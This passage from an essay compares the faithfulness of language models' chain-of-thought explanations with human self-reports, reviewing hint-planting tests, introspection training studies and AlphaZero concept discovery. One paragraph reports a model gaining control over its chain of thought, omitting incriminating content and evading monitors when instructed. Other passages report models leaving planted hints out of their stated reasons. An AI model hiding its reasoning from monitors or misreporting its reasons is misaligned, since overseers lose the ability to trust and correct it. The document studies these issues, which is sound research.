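When Mehta instructed the models to look for hints and report them, they did so every time, but their accuracy fell by 15.9 percentage points. They also reported hints in 68.2 per cent of questions that had none. That figure may be too high, because Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint" and "notice". If he graded these questions the same way, a reply saying the model had noticed no hints would have counted as a false report. A fair test of candour still has to count false reports as well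 as omissions, since a model that always reports a hint would otherwise get a perfect score.

### Whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the planted-hint test confuses an incomplete explanation with an unfaithful one. Every explanation leaves things out, and a chain of thought has to compress a computation spread over many parts of the network into a few sentences. A chain of thought that omits the hint may still describe real steps towards the answer.

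Zaman and Srivastava tested chains of thought from three small models. By the usual standard, at least 80 per cent were unfaithful. They then replaced each of these unfaithful chains with three dots. In many settings this changed more than 20 per cent of the answers, and in one setting 60 per cent, so the chains had influenced some of the answers. They also used a method that adjusts a model's weights to make it unlearn a single reasoning step. For one of the models, in at least half of the cases they could test, unlearning some step changed the answer the model gave when it wrote no reasoning.

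These results show that a chain of thought can help to cause an answer, but not that it gives an honest account of the causes. Suppose the professor's opinion leads the model to dwell on unreliable breath tests, and this then leads it to *Helicobacter*:

professor's opinion → reasoning about breath tests → *Helicobacter*

Zaman and Srivastava found evidence that a hint can affect a model's answer partly through its written reasoning, even when the reasoning never mentions the hint. The reasoning is then a real cause of the answer, and deleting it might well change the answer, but someone who reads only the reasoning does not learn what prompted it. Similarly, a physician may think of an ulcer because he missed one the week before, then give reasons that influence his diagnosis but don't mention the missed case.

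Their other argument is that the model often would mention the hint if it had more chances. They generated 128 responses to each question and kept the *n* responses that had switched to the suggested answer. If *c* of these mention the hint, the chance that at least one of *k* randomly chosen responses mentions it is

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* responses from *n*. If 3 of 20 responses mention the hint, for example, the chance is 15 per cent with one response and 60 per cent with five. For one model, the chance of finding a mention of the professor reached about 90 per cent with 16 responses, though for the other two it stayed below 50 per cent. For answer-key tags and for black squares marking the suggested option, extra responses made little difference.

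This shows that some models can mention a hint, but a user normally reads one explanation, not sixteen. Few patients would consider a physician candid if she admitted a drug company's influence in only one conversation out of sixteen. Whether an omission matters also depends on the question. Someone who asks how the model arrived at *Helicobacter* may be satisfied with a partial history, as Lewis allowed. Someone who asks why it chose *Helicobacter* rather than ibuprofen needs to know the one factor that differed between the two conversations, so an explanation that omits it doesn't answer her question.

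Similar failures occur on ordinary questions, without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for models that give contradictory answers to a question and its reverse. If a model says yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when asked whether the second is longer than the first, the facts it cites can't have decided both answers. Reasoning models were generally more faithful on these tests, but not entirely.

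Developers monitor models' chains of thought for misbehaviour, and this may be getting harder. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model has more control over its chain of thought than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"* quotes the model's documentation as calling the decrease in monitorability "substantial". OpenAI's evidence comes largely from tests in which it told the model to evade its monitors, so it shows what Astra can hide but doesn't measure how often its ordinary explanations are unfaithful.

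### People asked for their reasons

Norman Maier's 1931 experiment had the same basic design. He hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to reach one while holding the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it like a pendulum. When people were stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging as he walked past, and most then found this solution within 45 seconds. When asked how they had thought of it, people gave answers such as "It just dawned on me", and one, a psychology professor, described monkeys swinging from trees.

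Fewer than a third mentioned the moving cord, even after persistent questioning. Maier also showed some people a useless hint, a weight twirling on a cord, before the helpful one. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the helpful one had played any part.

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, collected such findings and added new experiments. In one, they laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings and asked 52 passers-by which was the best. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers suggested that position had influenced the choice, nearly everyone denied it.

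In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. The word pairs raised the frequency of related answers, such as "Tide", from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

People also reported influences that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson ran a power saw outside a room where students were watching a film. The noise didn't affect their ratings, but 55 per cent of the students who heard it said it had lowered at least one.

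Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people asked for their reasons use beliefs they share with everyone else to judge what would plausibly have caused their decision, rather than looking back at how they made it. Such explanations are right when the real cause is also a plausible one. Anthropic's researchers gave much the same explanation for Claude's claim that it carried the 1 when adding.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this idea by giving women a job applicant's file and varying five facts in it, such as whether the applicant was attractive or had spilled coffee at her interview. These women judged the applicant on four qualities and said how much each fact had affected their judgement. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how such facts would affect someone's judgement.

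For intelligence, the readers' reports closely matched the measured effects (correlation 0.94), but so did the outsiders' guesses (0.98). For how much they liked the applicant and how sympathetic and flexible she seemed, the readers' reports matched poorly (−0.31, 0.14 and 0.11), and the outsiders did about equally badly. Nisbett and Wilson therefore proposed that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. Researchers could hold language models to the same standard.

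In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. On some trials, the researchers used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. In the other cases, they gave reasons for a choice they had not made. One man said he liked earrings, though the woman he had chosen wore none. Johansson and Hall called this effect choice blindness.

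The experiment shows that people can give fluent, sincere reasons that can't have produced their choice, but not that their reasons are wrong when nobody swaps the photographs. In this respect it is weaker than a test with a planted hint, because the experimenters never learned what had attracted the man to the first face.

### Experts and the evidence they weigh

Most of these experiments used students or shoppers making unimportant choices. Psychologists have also studied whether experts know how they weigh evidence in their own field, in research that Nisbett and Wilson cite. A researcher gives an expert many invented cases that vary in a few respects, and fits an equation to the expert's decisions:

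judgement = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

Each *x* is a piece of evidence, such as a company's earnings or a patient's age, and each *w* is the weight the expert appears to have given it. The researcher then asks the expert to divide 100 points among the same pieces of evidence by importance, and compares the two sets of weights.

In 1972, Paul Slovic and colleagues compared the weights stockbrokers said they gave to different factors with weights fitted to their actual judgments, and found that the two often disagreed. More experienced brokers had less insight into their own weighting. People in such studies typically overrate minor factors and underrate the few that determine most of their decisions. General practitioners deciding whether to prescribe drugs for high cholesterol likewise named more factors than their decisions reflected.

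The fitted weights may not capture how a broker decides. If he cares about a company's debt only when its earnings are falling, a simple sum of factors will misrepresent him, and the mismatch with his stated weights may be the researcher's mistake. Dividing 100 points among factors is also an odd task that no client would ask of him. Still, Clancey's interviews give reason to expect the mismatch, because physicians in them often could not justify rules they followed.

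### When people's reports are reliable

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that Nisbett and Wilson had mostly studied reports that nobody should expect to be accurate. In their account, people can report what they are attending to while it is still in short-term memory. If someone asks later, or about something they never attended to, they have to reconstruct an answer, which may be wrong.

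The best reports come from people who think aloud as they work. Ericsson and Simon cite an experiment in which people stated a rule for sorting cards before placing each one. They broke their stated rule in only 11 of 34,408 trials. In another study, people gave reasons that fitted their choices in all but 2 of 1,962 trials.

By contrast, people asked a question such as "Why do you suppose you took more shock than average?" will probably guess, because they were never thinking about the average and can't answer from memory. The same applies to most comparisons between groups, because someone who saw one version of an experiment has no memory of how she would have behaved in the other.

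Young could put the same question to the same model twice, with and without the hint, because the model kept no memory of the first attempt, but Nisbett and Wilson had to compare different students. If the word pairs raised the share who said "Tide" from 10 to 20 per cent, about half of those students would have said it anyway. "My mother uses Tide" may have been the true explanation for many of them. Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that people may often have been right to consider some other factor more important.

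Smith and Miller (1978) objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. They also reanalysed the job-applicant experiment and found evidence that participants had some access to the causes of their judgements. The group averages had hidden this, because a group's average report can be wrong even when individuals can partly tell what affected them. Nisbett and Wilson had not claimed that people are always wrong, and they accepted that careful coaching and immediate questions might improve reports, so the dispute was mainly about how far to generalise.

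A chain of thought resembles thinking aloud in that it comes before the answer. However, people thinking aloud are told to say whatever passes through their minds, whereas developers train models to write text that leads to correct answers. A model also does not need to write down a hint to keep using it, because the hint remains in the prompt. Ericsson and Simon quote the psychologist Karl Duncker, who warned in 1945 that a think-aloud record is fairly reliable about what it contains but not about what it omits. Zaman and Srivastava defend chains of thought in much the same way.

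Ericsson and Simon's account also explains why experts may be worse than beginners at reporting how they decide. Practice makes the steps of a task automatic, and people no longer attend to automatic steps, so they can't report them. A specialist who recognises a rash at a glance may have to invent the reasoning that a student would actually use.

### The case for and against a double standard

John Zerilli and colleagues argue in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019) that if people often can't say what influenced them, it may be unfair to demand that machines do so. They think critics overestimate how transparent people are and so hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard. A judge or a loan officer gives reasons for a decision by saying what she believed and what she was trying to achieve, and nobody asks her to explain how her brain works. Zerilli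 and colleagues would ask for the same kind of reasons from an automated system, and doubt that a description of its inner workings would be more useful.

The planted-hint test requires only an ordinary reason, such as "I relied on the professor's opinion." Any patient could understand that reason, and a model can give it without describing its weights. A model that omits it therefore fails by the standard Zerilli and colleagues recommend. People fail by that standard too, however, and Zerilli and colleagues would then argue that both failures deserve the same response.

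*Algorithmic and Human Decision Making* (Günther and Kasirzadeh, 2022) defends the double standard, arguing that some situations, particularly in automated transport, call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Driving shows why this might be so. If a driver misses a stop sign because the sun was in her eyes, other people understand the mistake and know roughly when it will happen again. A network that reads road signs may misread one because of a few stickers that no driver would notice. An everyday explanation such as "It took the sign for a speed limit" does not tell an engineer which other signs the network might misread.

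There are other reasons to ask more of machines. A physician's unexamined habit affects her own patients, whereas thousands of hospitals may use the same model and repeat the same mistake. Colleagues also know much about how physicians make mistakes, such as through tiredness or the influence of a memorable recent case, and can ask about it, but they have much less experience with how models fail.

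Models are also easier to check than people. Nobody can wipe a physician's memory and show her the same patient without the colleague's note, but anyone with access to a model can rerun the case without the note in seconds. A hospital that has measured how often a colleague's opinion sways its model doesn't have to rely on the model's stated reasons to detect that influence. This supports holding models to a higher standard of testing, which Zerilli and colleagues could accept without expecting a model's stated reasons to be better than a person's.

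### Giving experts and models the same test

Nobody in the stocking experiment mentioned position, whereas the models in Young's study acknowledged about 70 per cent of the influences on them. These figures are not directly comparable, because a professor's opinion is written in the question and is a more obvious thing to mention than the position of a pair of stockings. The closest equivalent in Young's study was moving the wrong answer to position (A), but he left it out of the comparison between hints because it changed so few answers and the word search had no added text to look for.

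A fair comparison would give physicians and models the same cases and the same misleading additions, such as a note with a colleague's wrong diagnosis. Suppose 100 physicians see the note and 30 of them choose the colleague's diagnosis, while only 10 of another 100 choose it without the note. The note swayed about 20 of the 30, though nobody can tell which. If 12 of the 30 mention the note as a reason, then at most about 12 of the 20 it swayed, or 60 per cent, acknowledged its influence. The researchers would have to calculate the models' acknowledgement rate in the same way, even though they could run each model on the same case with and without the note.

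Both groups would also need to explain themselves at the same stage of the decision. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so models should be compared with physicians who think aloud as they decide, not with ones who fill in a questionnaire an hour later. The same graders should judge all the explanations without knowing their source. Some notes should be known to have no effect, to catch people and models that report influences they never had. Outsiders should also guess the influences from the case alone, as in the job-applicant experiment. Comparing their guesses with the explanations would show whether either group knows more about itself than an outsider could infer.

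None of the experiments described here meets these conditions, so they can't show whether experts explain their own verdicts more faithfully than models do. They support the standard reading only by showing that an expert's explanation isn't automatically faithful because the expert is human. The result of a comparison might also vary between physicians. If Ericsson and Simon are right, a junior doctor who works through a case step by step should describe her reasons more faithfully than a specialist who recognises the disease at once, even though the specialist's diagnosis is more likely to be correct.

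## Training a model to describe its own computations

Nisbett and Wilson's standard is that a self-report should be more accurate than an outsider's guess. Researchers have begun to apply it to language models by training them to answer questions about their own workings. Philosophers say that a person has privileged access to her own mental states if she can know them in a way that nobody else can. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person knows directly but others have to infer from her expression or from what she tells them.

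In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026, first released in November 2025), Li, Guo and colleagues tried to connect how a model computes with how it describes its computations, a connection Claude seemed to lack when it described its addition. They tested what they call the privileged access hypothesis, that a model trained to explain its own computations will do so more accurately than a different model given the same training.

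### Three questions with checkable answers

Li and colleagues trained explainer models to answer three questions about how a target model works. Each explainer started out as either a copy of the target or a different model.

| Question | Source of the reference answer | Example of an answer |
|---|---|---|
| What activates this feature? | A published description, which another language model wrote after reading texts that activate the feature | City names |
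| What happens if someone replaces this internal activity? | The researchers ran the target on "Paris is the capital of", swapped in some of its activity from "Rome is the capital of", and recorded the output | The output would change to Italy |
| What happens if someone removes this part of the input? | The researchers gave the target a multiple-choice question with a hint, then without it | The answer would change to C |

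The answers about replaced activity and removed hints are measurements of what the target model did, but the feature descriptions are machine-generated interpretations, and some are wrong.

Training adjusts the explainer's weights to reduce this loss:

*L* = −average over questions of log *p*(*E* | *q*)

*q* is a question, *E* is its reference answer, and *p* is the probability that the explainer assigns to that answer. A question contributes 0.69 to the average if *p* is 0.5, and 0.11 if *p* is 0.9. This is the ordinary way to train a language model on examples. It rewards the explainer for matching the reference answer, whether or not that answer is right, and doesn't require the explainer to examine anything inside itself.

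### One feature, from input to score

One of the features comes from layer 9 of Llama-3.1-8B, the model in which Goodfire studied addition. It is active on phrases such as "rather than" and "not". In the network, the feature is a direction, which the researchers can write as a list of 4,096 numbers.

The explainer receives a question such as "What does this mean at layer 9?", with the feature's list of numbers where a word's numbers would normally go. Its input includes none of the texts that activate the feature. For this feature, the trained explainer produced the description "phrases that indicate comparisons or contrasts in ideas or concepts". The reference description was technical terms related to computing. A third language model, GPT-4.1-mini, compared the two descriptions on a five-point scale from 0 to 1 and gave the explainer's description a 0.

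Li and colleagues read 100 of the explainer's answers that scored 0 and blamed the explainer alone for only about 27 of them. In about 44 cases the reference was wrong or vague, in 11 the judge had made a mistake, and in 18 the feature was active so rarely that it was hard to describe. Because they checked only answers that scored 0, they would have missed any high scores the explainer got by learning and repeating the reference-writer's habitual mistakes.

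The researchers also tested each description against the feature's real activity instead of a reference description. A separate model used the description to predict where in a text the feature would be active, and the researchers correlated its predictions with the real activity. By this measure, the trained Llama's descriptions scored 45.1 out of 100, slightly higher than the 43.3 for the reference descriptions it was trained on.

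### Who explains Llama best

Li and colleagues held back 1,550 features from training and used them to compare explainers of Llama-3.1-8B. They also tested how well the explainers described the model's whole activity at a word, a task none of them had seen in training. In this table, similarity measures how closely an explainer's internal activity matches Llama's on the same text.

| Explainer | Similarity to target | Held-out features (judge's score) | Whole activity (predicted against real) |
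|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B itself | Same model | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 97% | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85% | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 21% | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Nearest neighbour | – | 58.5 | 38.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without training | Same model | 40.1 | 43.3 |

The nearest-neighbour method finds the most similar feature in the training set and repeats its description. The trained Llama beat it by about 18 points on held-out features, so it had learned to do more than look up answers. It also beat Qwen3-8B, a model of about the same size from another developer, and needed much less data. With 0.8 per cent of the training features, Llama reached 71 per cent of its final score from the judge, while Qwen reached 35 per cent of its own final score, which was lower.

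But two close relatives did as well as Llama-3.1-8B on held-out features: its predecessor Llama-3-8B, which has the same design and very similar training, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the same model after extra training to follow instructions. Both scored about one point higher, a difference too small to be meaningful, but there is no sign of an advantage for the model itself. When Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Google's Gemma-2-9B, the instruction-trained version scored 57.1 and Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43.5.

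This is hard to reconcile with privileged access in the philosophers' sense. A woman doesn't have privileged access to her own hunger if her sister can report it just as accurately. Li and colleagues interpret the results using a looser sense of the term, which counts a model's variants along with the model itself. They suggest that an explainer does better the more its internal activity resembles the target's.

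A shared format could account for much of that advantage. Llama and its close relatives receive a feature in the numerical code they already use, whereas Qwen and the 70-billion-weight Llama need an extra layer to translate it. The larger Llama scored 63.9 when that layer started from random numbers, and 74.1 when the researchers first trained the layer to line up the two models' activity. Better translation therefore closed most of the gap with the smaller model, though the larger one still did much worse on whole activity. An advantage that comes from a familiar format doesn't show that a model has special knowledge of its own computations.

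Li and colleagues compared only Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the other two questions, so their results don't show how well a closely related model would have done. When Qwen was the target, it predicted the exact result of replacing internal activity 64.0 per cent of the time, compared with 54.1 per cent for Llama. For removing a hint, the figures were 83.4 and 58.1 per cent. When Llama was the target, it outperformed Qwen by about 7 percentage points on both questions.

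Neither result requires the explainer to observe its own workings. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen without showing it the replacement activity, its score fell only from 64.0 to 59.9, still above Llama's score with the activity. Most of the skill must come from the text of the question and familiarity with how Qwen usually answers. The question about removing a hint includes no internal activity. Qwen could answer it by working through the multiple-choice question again as though the hint weren't there, which would produce an answer close to the one it gives without the hint.

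Training still made a large difference. Removing the hint changed Qwen's answer on about two-thirds of the test questions, but before training Qwen predicted a change only 8.6 per cent of the time. That low rate fits the earlier finding that models often leave planted hints out of their stated reasons, and the improvement suggests that training can partly correct this.

### Whether the trained model still describes itself

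Li and colleagues changed only the explainer's weights, so after training the explainer is not quite the same model as the target it describes. They acknowledge that "explaining itself" is therefore a loose description. A trained Llama might describe the original Llama accurately but be wrong about its own current behaviour.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on explanations of its earlier behaviour, with a second term in the loss to discourage that behaviour from changing. The behaviour still changed a little, so for some inputs the old explanation no longer matched what the model did. On those inputs, the model described its current behaviour rather than its earlier behaviour 79 per cent of the time for multiple-choice questions with hints, 82 per cent for judgements about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute, and 63 per cent for refusals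 of requests.

Without the second term, the behaviour changed more and the explanations matched the old behaviour better. Guo and colleagues also swapped activity between pairs of prompts and found that swaps that changed the model's answer tended to change its explanation too (correlation 0.89). This is better evidence of self-description than a high score would be, because the model had no examples of the correct answers to copy. The trained explanations seem to depend on some of the same activity as the behaviour, unlike Claude's account of carrying the 1.

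### Other tests of self-knowledge

*Looking Inward* (Binder and colleagues, 2024) had already found that a model trained to predict its own behaviour was more accurate than another model predicting it from the same information. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) warns that such an advantage may only reflect differences between the two models, such as their training data. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) adds that a model could predict its behaviour by simulating it, without representing its own states. The same objection applies to the hint question in Li and colleagues' study.

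*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, 2025) describes a test closer to the one psychologists gave stockbrokers. The researchers trained models to make choices using randomly chosen weights for different attributes, then asked them to report the weights. Because the weights were random, a model couldn't get them right by saying what most people would value. The models reported them accurately. Further training made the reports more accurate and improved reports about other decisions. Even so, a model may have stored facts about its preferences during training and recited them later, as someone might say "I always go for the cheapest" without examining how they made today's choice.

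Later studies have reached different conclusions about whether a model has an advantage over outsiders in describing its own computations. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, looked for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edited the prompts to find the cause. For example, Google's Gemma-3-27B misread a short piece of code in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". They then trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to predict the effects of such edits, each on data about itself and on data about the other. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

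By contrast, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanations of its own answers help others predict its behaviour more than explanations by outside models do, even when the outside models are stronger. The tasks may account for the disagreement. Qwen can rework a multiple-choice question internally more easily than it can predict what it would have written in a long reply to an edited prompt. A survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions but is neither universal nor reliable. It also compares this research with MYCIN's explanation system, though a language model has no rule to display and would have to learn to put its internal states into words.

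*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which Jack Lindsey, of Anthropic, told Claude models that someone might inject a "thought" into their activity. On some trials, he then added the activity pattern for a concept, such as writing in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes reported an injection and correctly named the concept. It reported the injection immediately, before its own text could have revealed the concept.

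Singh and colleagues accept that this test requires information from inside the model, but they doubt that it shows a model monitoring its states. An injection makes the model's activity unusual, and a model that noticed only that something was odd would give the same reports. They therefore added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without an injection. Four open models often reported injections in these trials too, even when told to distinguish injections from the effects of the prompt. The researchers could not run this version on the Claude model that Lindsey used, so that model may be better at telling them apart.

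### What a model can put into words

A model may be able to report some of its internal contents and not others. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the reportable ones in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They measured how a small change in the activity of one layer affects what the model is likely to say, now or later, and averaged the result over 1,000 texts to remove effects that occur only in a particular text. This gave them, for each word in the model's vocabulary, a pattern of activity that indicates the model is ready to say that word.

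In one experiment, researchers asked Claude to think of a sport and then name it. Claude's internal pattern for "soccer" was strongly active just before Claude answered "Soccer". When the researchers replaced that pattern with the one for "rugby", Claude answered "Rugby".

They then split the activity for a whole concept into a part made up of these word patterns, which accounted for only 6 to 7 per cent of the variation, and a remainder. Swapping the word-pattern part between two concepts brought the new concept into Claude's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials, compared with only 5 per cent when they swapped the much larger remainder at the same strength.

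A model can also use information that isn't in this reportable form. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. Claude supplied an adjective when they asked for the next word, but the word "adjective" appeared among the active patterns only when they asked for the part of speech. Similarly, people can follow a rule of grammar that they can't state.

This may be why Claude could not describe its addition. The estimate of the sum and the table of last digits may belong to the activity that the model uses but can't put into words. Nobody has checked this for 36 + 59, though, and some arithmetic does appear in a form the model can report. When Gurnee and colleagues told Claude to work out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence, the patterns for "nine" and then "seven" became active.

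### Better traces and explanations

Li and colleagues trained models to give three kinds of answer, which differ in how much they resemble an expert's explanation. An answer such as "This feature responds to phrases of contrast" labels one part of the trace. The label helps a researcher read the trace, but it doesn't identify the cause of any particular output.

The answer about replaced activity comes closer, because it predicts the result of an intervention, as Woodward requires. But "the output would change to Italy" doesn't explain why the output would change. Someone who could predict every such result without running the network might still not know how it stores the capitals of countries.

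The model's answer about the hint, "Without the hint I would have said C", comes closest to an expert's explanation of her verdict. It is short, contrastive and testable, and a patient could understand it. If a physician could say as reliably as the model whether a colleague's note had changed her diagnosis, she would know more about her own judgement than most of the people in Nisbett and Wilson's experiments knew about theirs.

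In all three cases, though, the person asking has already picked out the factor. Li and colleagues' explainer learns to say whether the hint mattered, but only when someone asks about the hint, whereas the physician with the ulcer patient picked out the ibuprofen himself. Karvonen and colleagues found it harder to train models to pick out the factor themselves. Models trained to answer yes or no about a proposed edit did well on new kinds of prompt. When the researchers trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, the explanations helped weaker models predict that behaviour but misled stronger ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong.

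Tools that translate a model's internal activity into words have a related weakness. Karvonen and colleagues tested one on cases where they knew a feature of the prompt had caused the behaviour. Its descriptions usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but stated that one caused the other in only 0.6 per cent of cases. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that for some tasks such descriptions add nothing to what a reader could learn from the input text.

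These results give some support to the complexity reading for explanations of the output, since a trained model can state a fact about billions of operations in one checkable sentence. They don't extend to explanations of the world. A pneumonia network with this training could correctly report that it relies on asthma and still have no information about intensive care.

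## Chess grandmasters learning from AlphaZero

Every feature that Li and colleagues' explainers learned to describe already had a description in English. A network might also rely on concepts that nobody has a word for, and the most likely place to find them is a network that outperforms every expert. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, plays chess better than any person. It has no language, and it was trained without human games, starting with random weights and improving by playing against itself.

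AlphaZero consists of a network and a search program. The network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an expected result for the game. The search program uses these numbers to explore where the promising moves lead, then picks a move.

Chess also avoids the problem that made the asthma records misleading. AlphaZero learned by trying moves and seeing what followed, so its training data include the results of its own interventions. A player can also check any claim about a move by working out the possible replies. Explaining why a move is good therefore explains something about the world, though a very small one with known rules, while explaining why AlphaZero chose the move explains the model's output.

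### Human concepts inside AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) first looked for concepts that chess players already have. They defined each concept as a rule that assigns a number to any position, such as 1 if the player has both bishops and 0 if not. They took more complicated concepts, such as how freely the pieces can move, from the code of Stockfish, another chess program.

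The researchers ran up to 100,000 positions from human games through AlphaZero and recorded the activity of all 16,384 units in a layer. They then fitted a simple predictor, called a probe, for each concept:

predicted value = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*

Each *z* is the activity of one unit, each *w* is a weight, and *b* is a constant. The fitting procedure penalises weights other than zero, so the probe can use only a few units and can't do much chess reasoning of its own. They scored each probe on new positions:

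*r*² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. For comparison, the researchers also fitted probes to the raw board and to random numbers.

Many human concepts were easier to read from AlphaZero's activity than from the raw board. A probe could predict Stockfish's overall score for a position from the tenth layer of a well-trained network, with an *r*² above 0.75, but could hardly predict it early in training. Another probe could tell whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, which suggests that the network calculates at least one move ahead even without the search program. Some concepts, especially ones about pawns, were hard or impossible to read.

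A successful probe shows that information about a concept is present in the network, but not that the network uses it. Suppose the toy network for ulcers had a second hidden unit that copied the ibuprofen input and had an outgoing weight of 0. A probe could read ibuprofen use from that unit perfectly, yet removing the unit would never change the output.

A probe may also detect something that is only correlated with the concept. McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where their probe for Stockfish's score was most wrong. In all 12 of those where it was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. The probe was apparently responding partly to that possible capture, which Stockfish accounts for in its search rather than in the score.

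Intervening would help separate these possibilities, but changing one chess concept alone is hard. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check. The researchers could change the network's activity directly, but that might produce a state that never occurs in play. McGrath and colleagues therefore claim only a correlation between AlphaZero's activity and human concepts.

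*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Adam Karvonen, which found that a network trained only on written lists of moves represents the board. The study also provides some evidence that the network uses this representation in its computations.

### Finding ideas that have no name

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero has and people lack. They used AlphaZero's own choices to look for these ideas, because they couldn't fit a probe when nobody could label the positions in which an unknown idea was present.

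They began with positions where AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version of it preferred different moves, since AlphaZero had probably learned the right move late in training. For each position, the search program supplied the line of play it favoured and others it had rejected. The researchers then looked for a direction in the network's activity, a list of weights *v* that gives the favoured line a higher score than the rejected ones at every step:

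minimise |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … such that *v*·*z*⁺ ≥ *v*·*z*⁻ at every step

Here *z*⁺ is the activity in the favoured line, *z*⁻ is the activity in a rejected line, and the dot means multiplying two lists item by item and adding the results. Minimising the weights keeps the direction simple. Setting every weight to zero would satisfy this formula, so in practice the favoured line's result has to exceed the rejected line's by some margin. For an idea about avoiding something, the inequality is reversed.

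Suppose a layer had only three units, with this activity:

| | After one move | After two moves |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured line | 3, 1, 4 | 4, 2, 1 |
| Rejected line | 1, 1, 5 | 2, 3, 1 |

The direction (1, 0, 0) works because the favoured line scores higher than the other line at both steps, 3 against 1 and then 4 against 2. The direction (0, 0, 1) fails because the favoured line scores lower at the first step, 4 against 5. The direction (1, 1, 0) also separates the lines, but it uses two units where one is enough.

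Many directions found this way will be useless because they fit one position by accident, so the researchers tested whether another network could learn the idea each one represented. They collected more positions where the same direction separated the favoured line from a rejected one. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of those positions. They trained it to copy AlphaZero's moves in some of the positions and tested it on the rest. Other students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games improved less. This stage eliminated 97.6 per cent of the directions.

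Finally, the researchers tested for novelty. They ran 17,184 positions from grandmasters' games and the same number from AlphaZero's games through the network, and extracted the main patterns of activity from each set. They kept a direction only if AlphaZero's patterns could reproduce it more accurately than an equal number of patterns from the grandmasters' set, whatever that number was. This removed another 27.1 per cent, so fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates survived.

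This is a weak test of whether an idea is new to people. It compares the games people have played, as AlphaZero represents them, rather than what players know. Grandmasters may understand an idea but avoid it because it is too risky to calculate at the board.

### A bishop move that provokes a pawn

One surviving idea led to a puzzle in which White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster who tried it moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero moved the bishop to g5, where Black can attack it by advancing a pawn from h7 to h6. The bishop then retreats to e3.

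This loses White no time. If Black advances the pawn at once, the position is the same as if the bishop had gone straight to e3, with Black to move, except that the pawn is on h6, which weakens the shelter around Black's king. In one continuation, White gives up the queen, conventionally worth 9 points, for a knight and a bishop worth 6 together. According to Schut and colleagues, White is better after this sacrifice if the pawn is on h6, but has a lost position if it is still on h7.

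This explanation comes close to Woodward's ideal because only the pawn's position differs between the two outcomes. It is also contrastive, since it gives a player a reason to move the bishop to g5 rather than e3.

An earlier version of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), quotes the grandmaster's reaction to AlphaZero's solution: "9.Bg5 is clever as it provokes h6". But the grandmaster valued the pawn on h6 for other reasons. It weakens one of Black's attacking plans and gives White's advancing pawns a target. The main line from AlphaZero's search, which the grandmaster had seen, contains no queen sacrifice.

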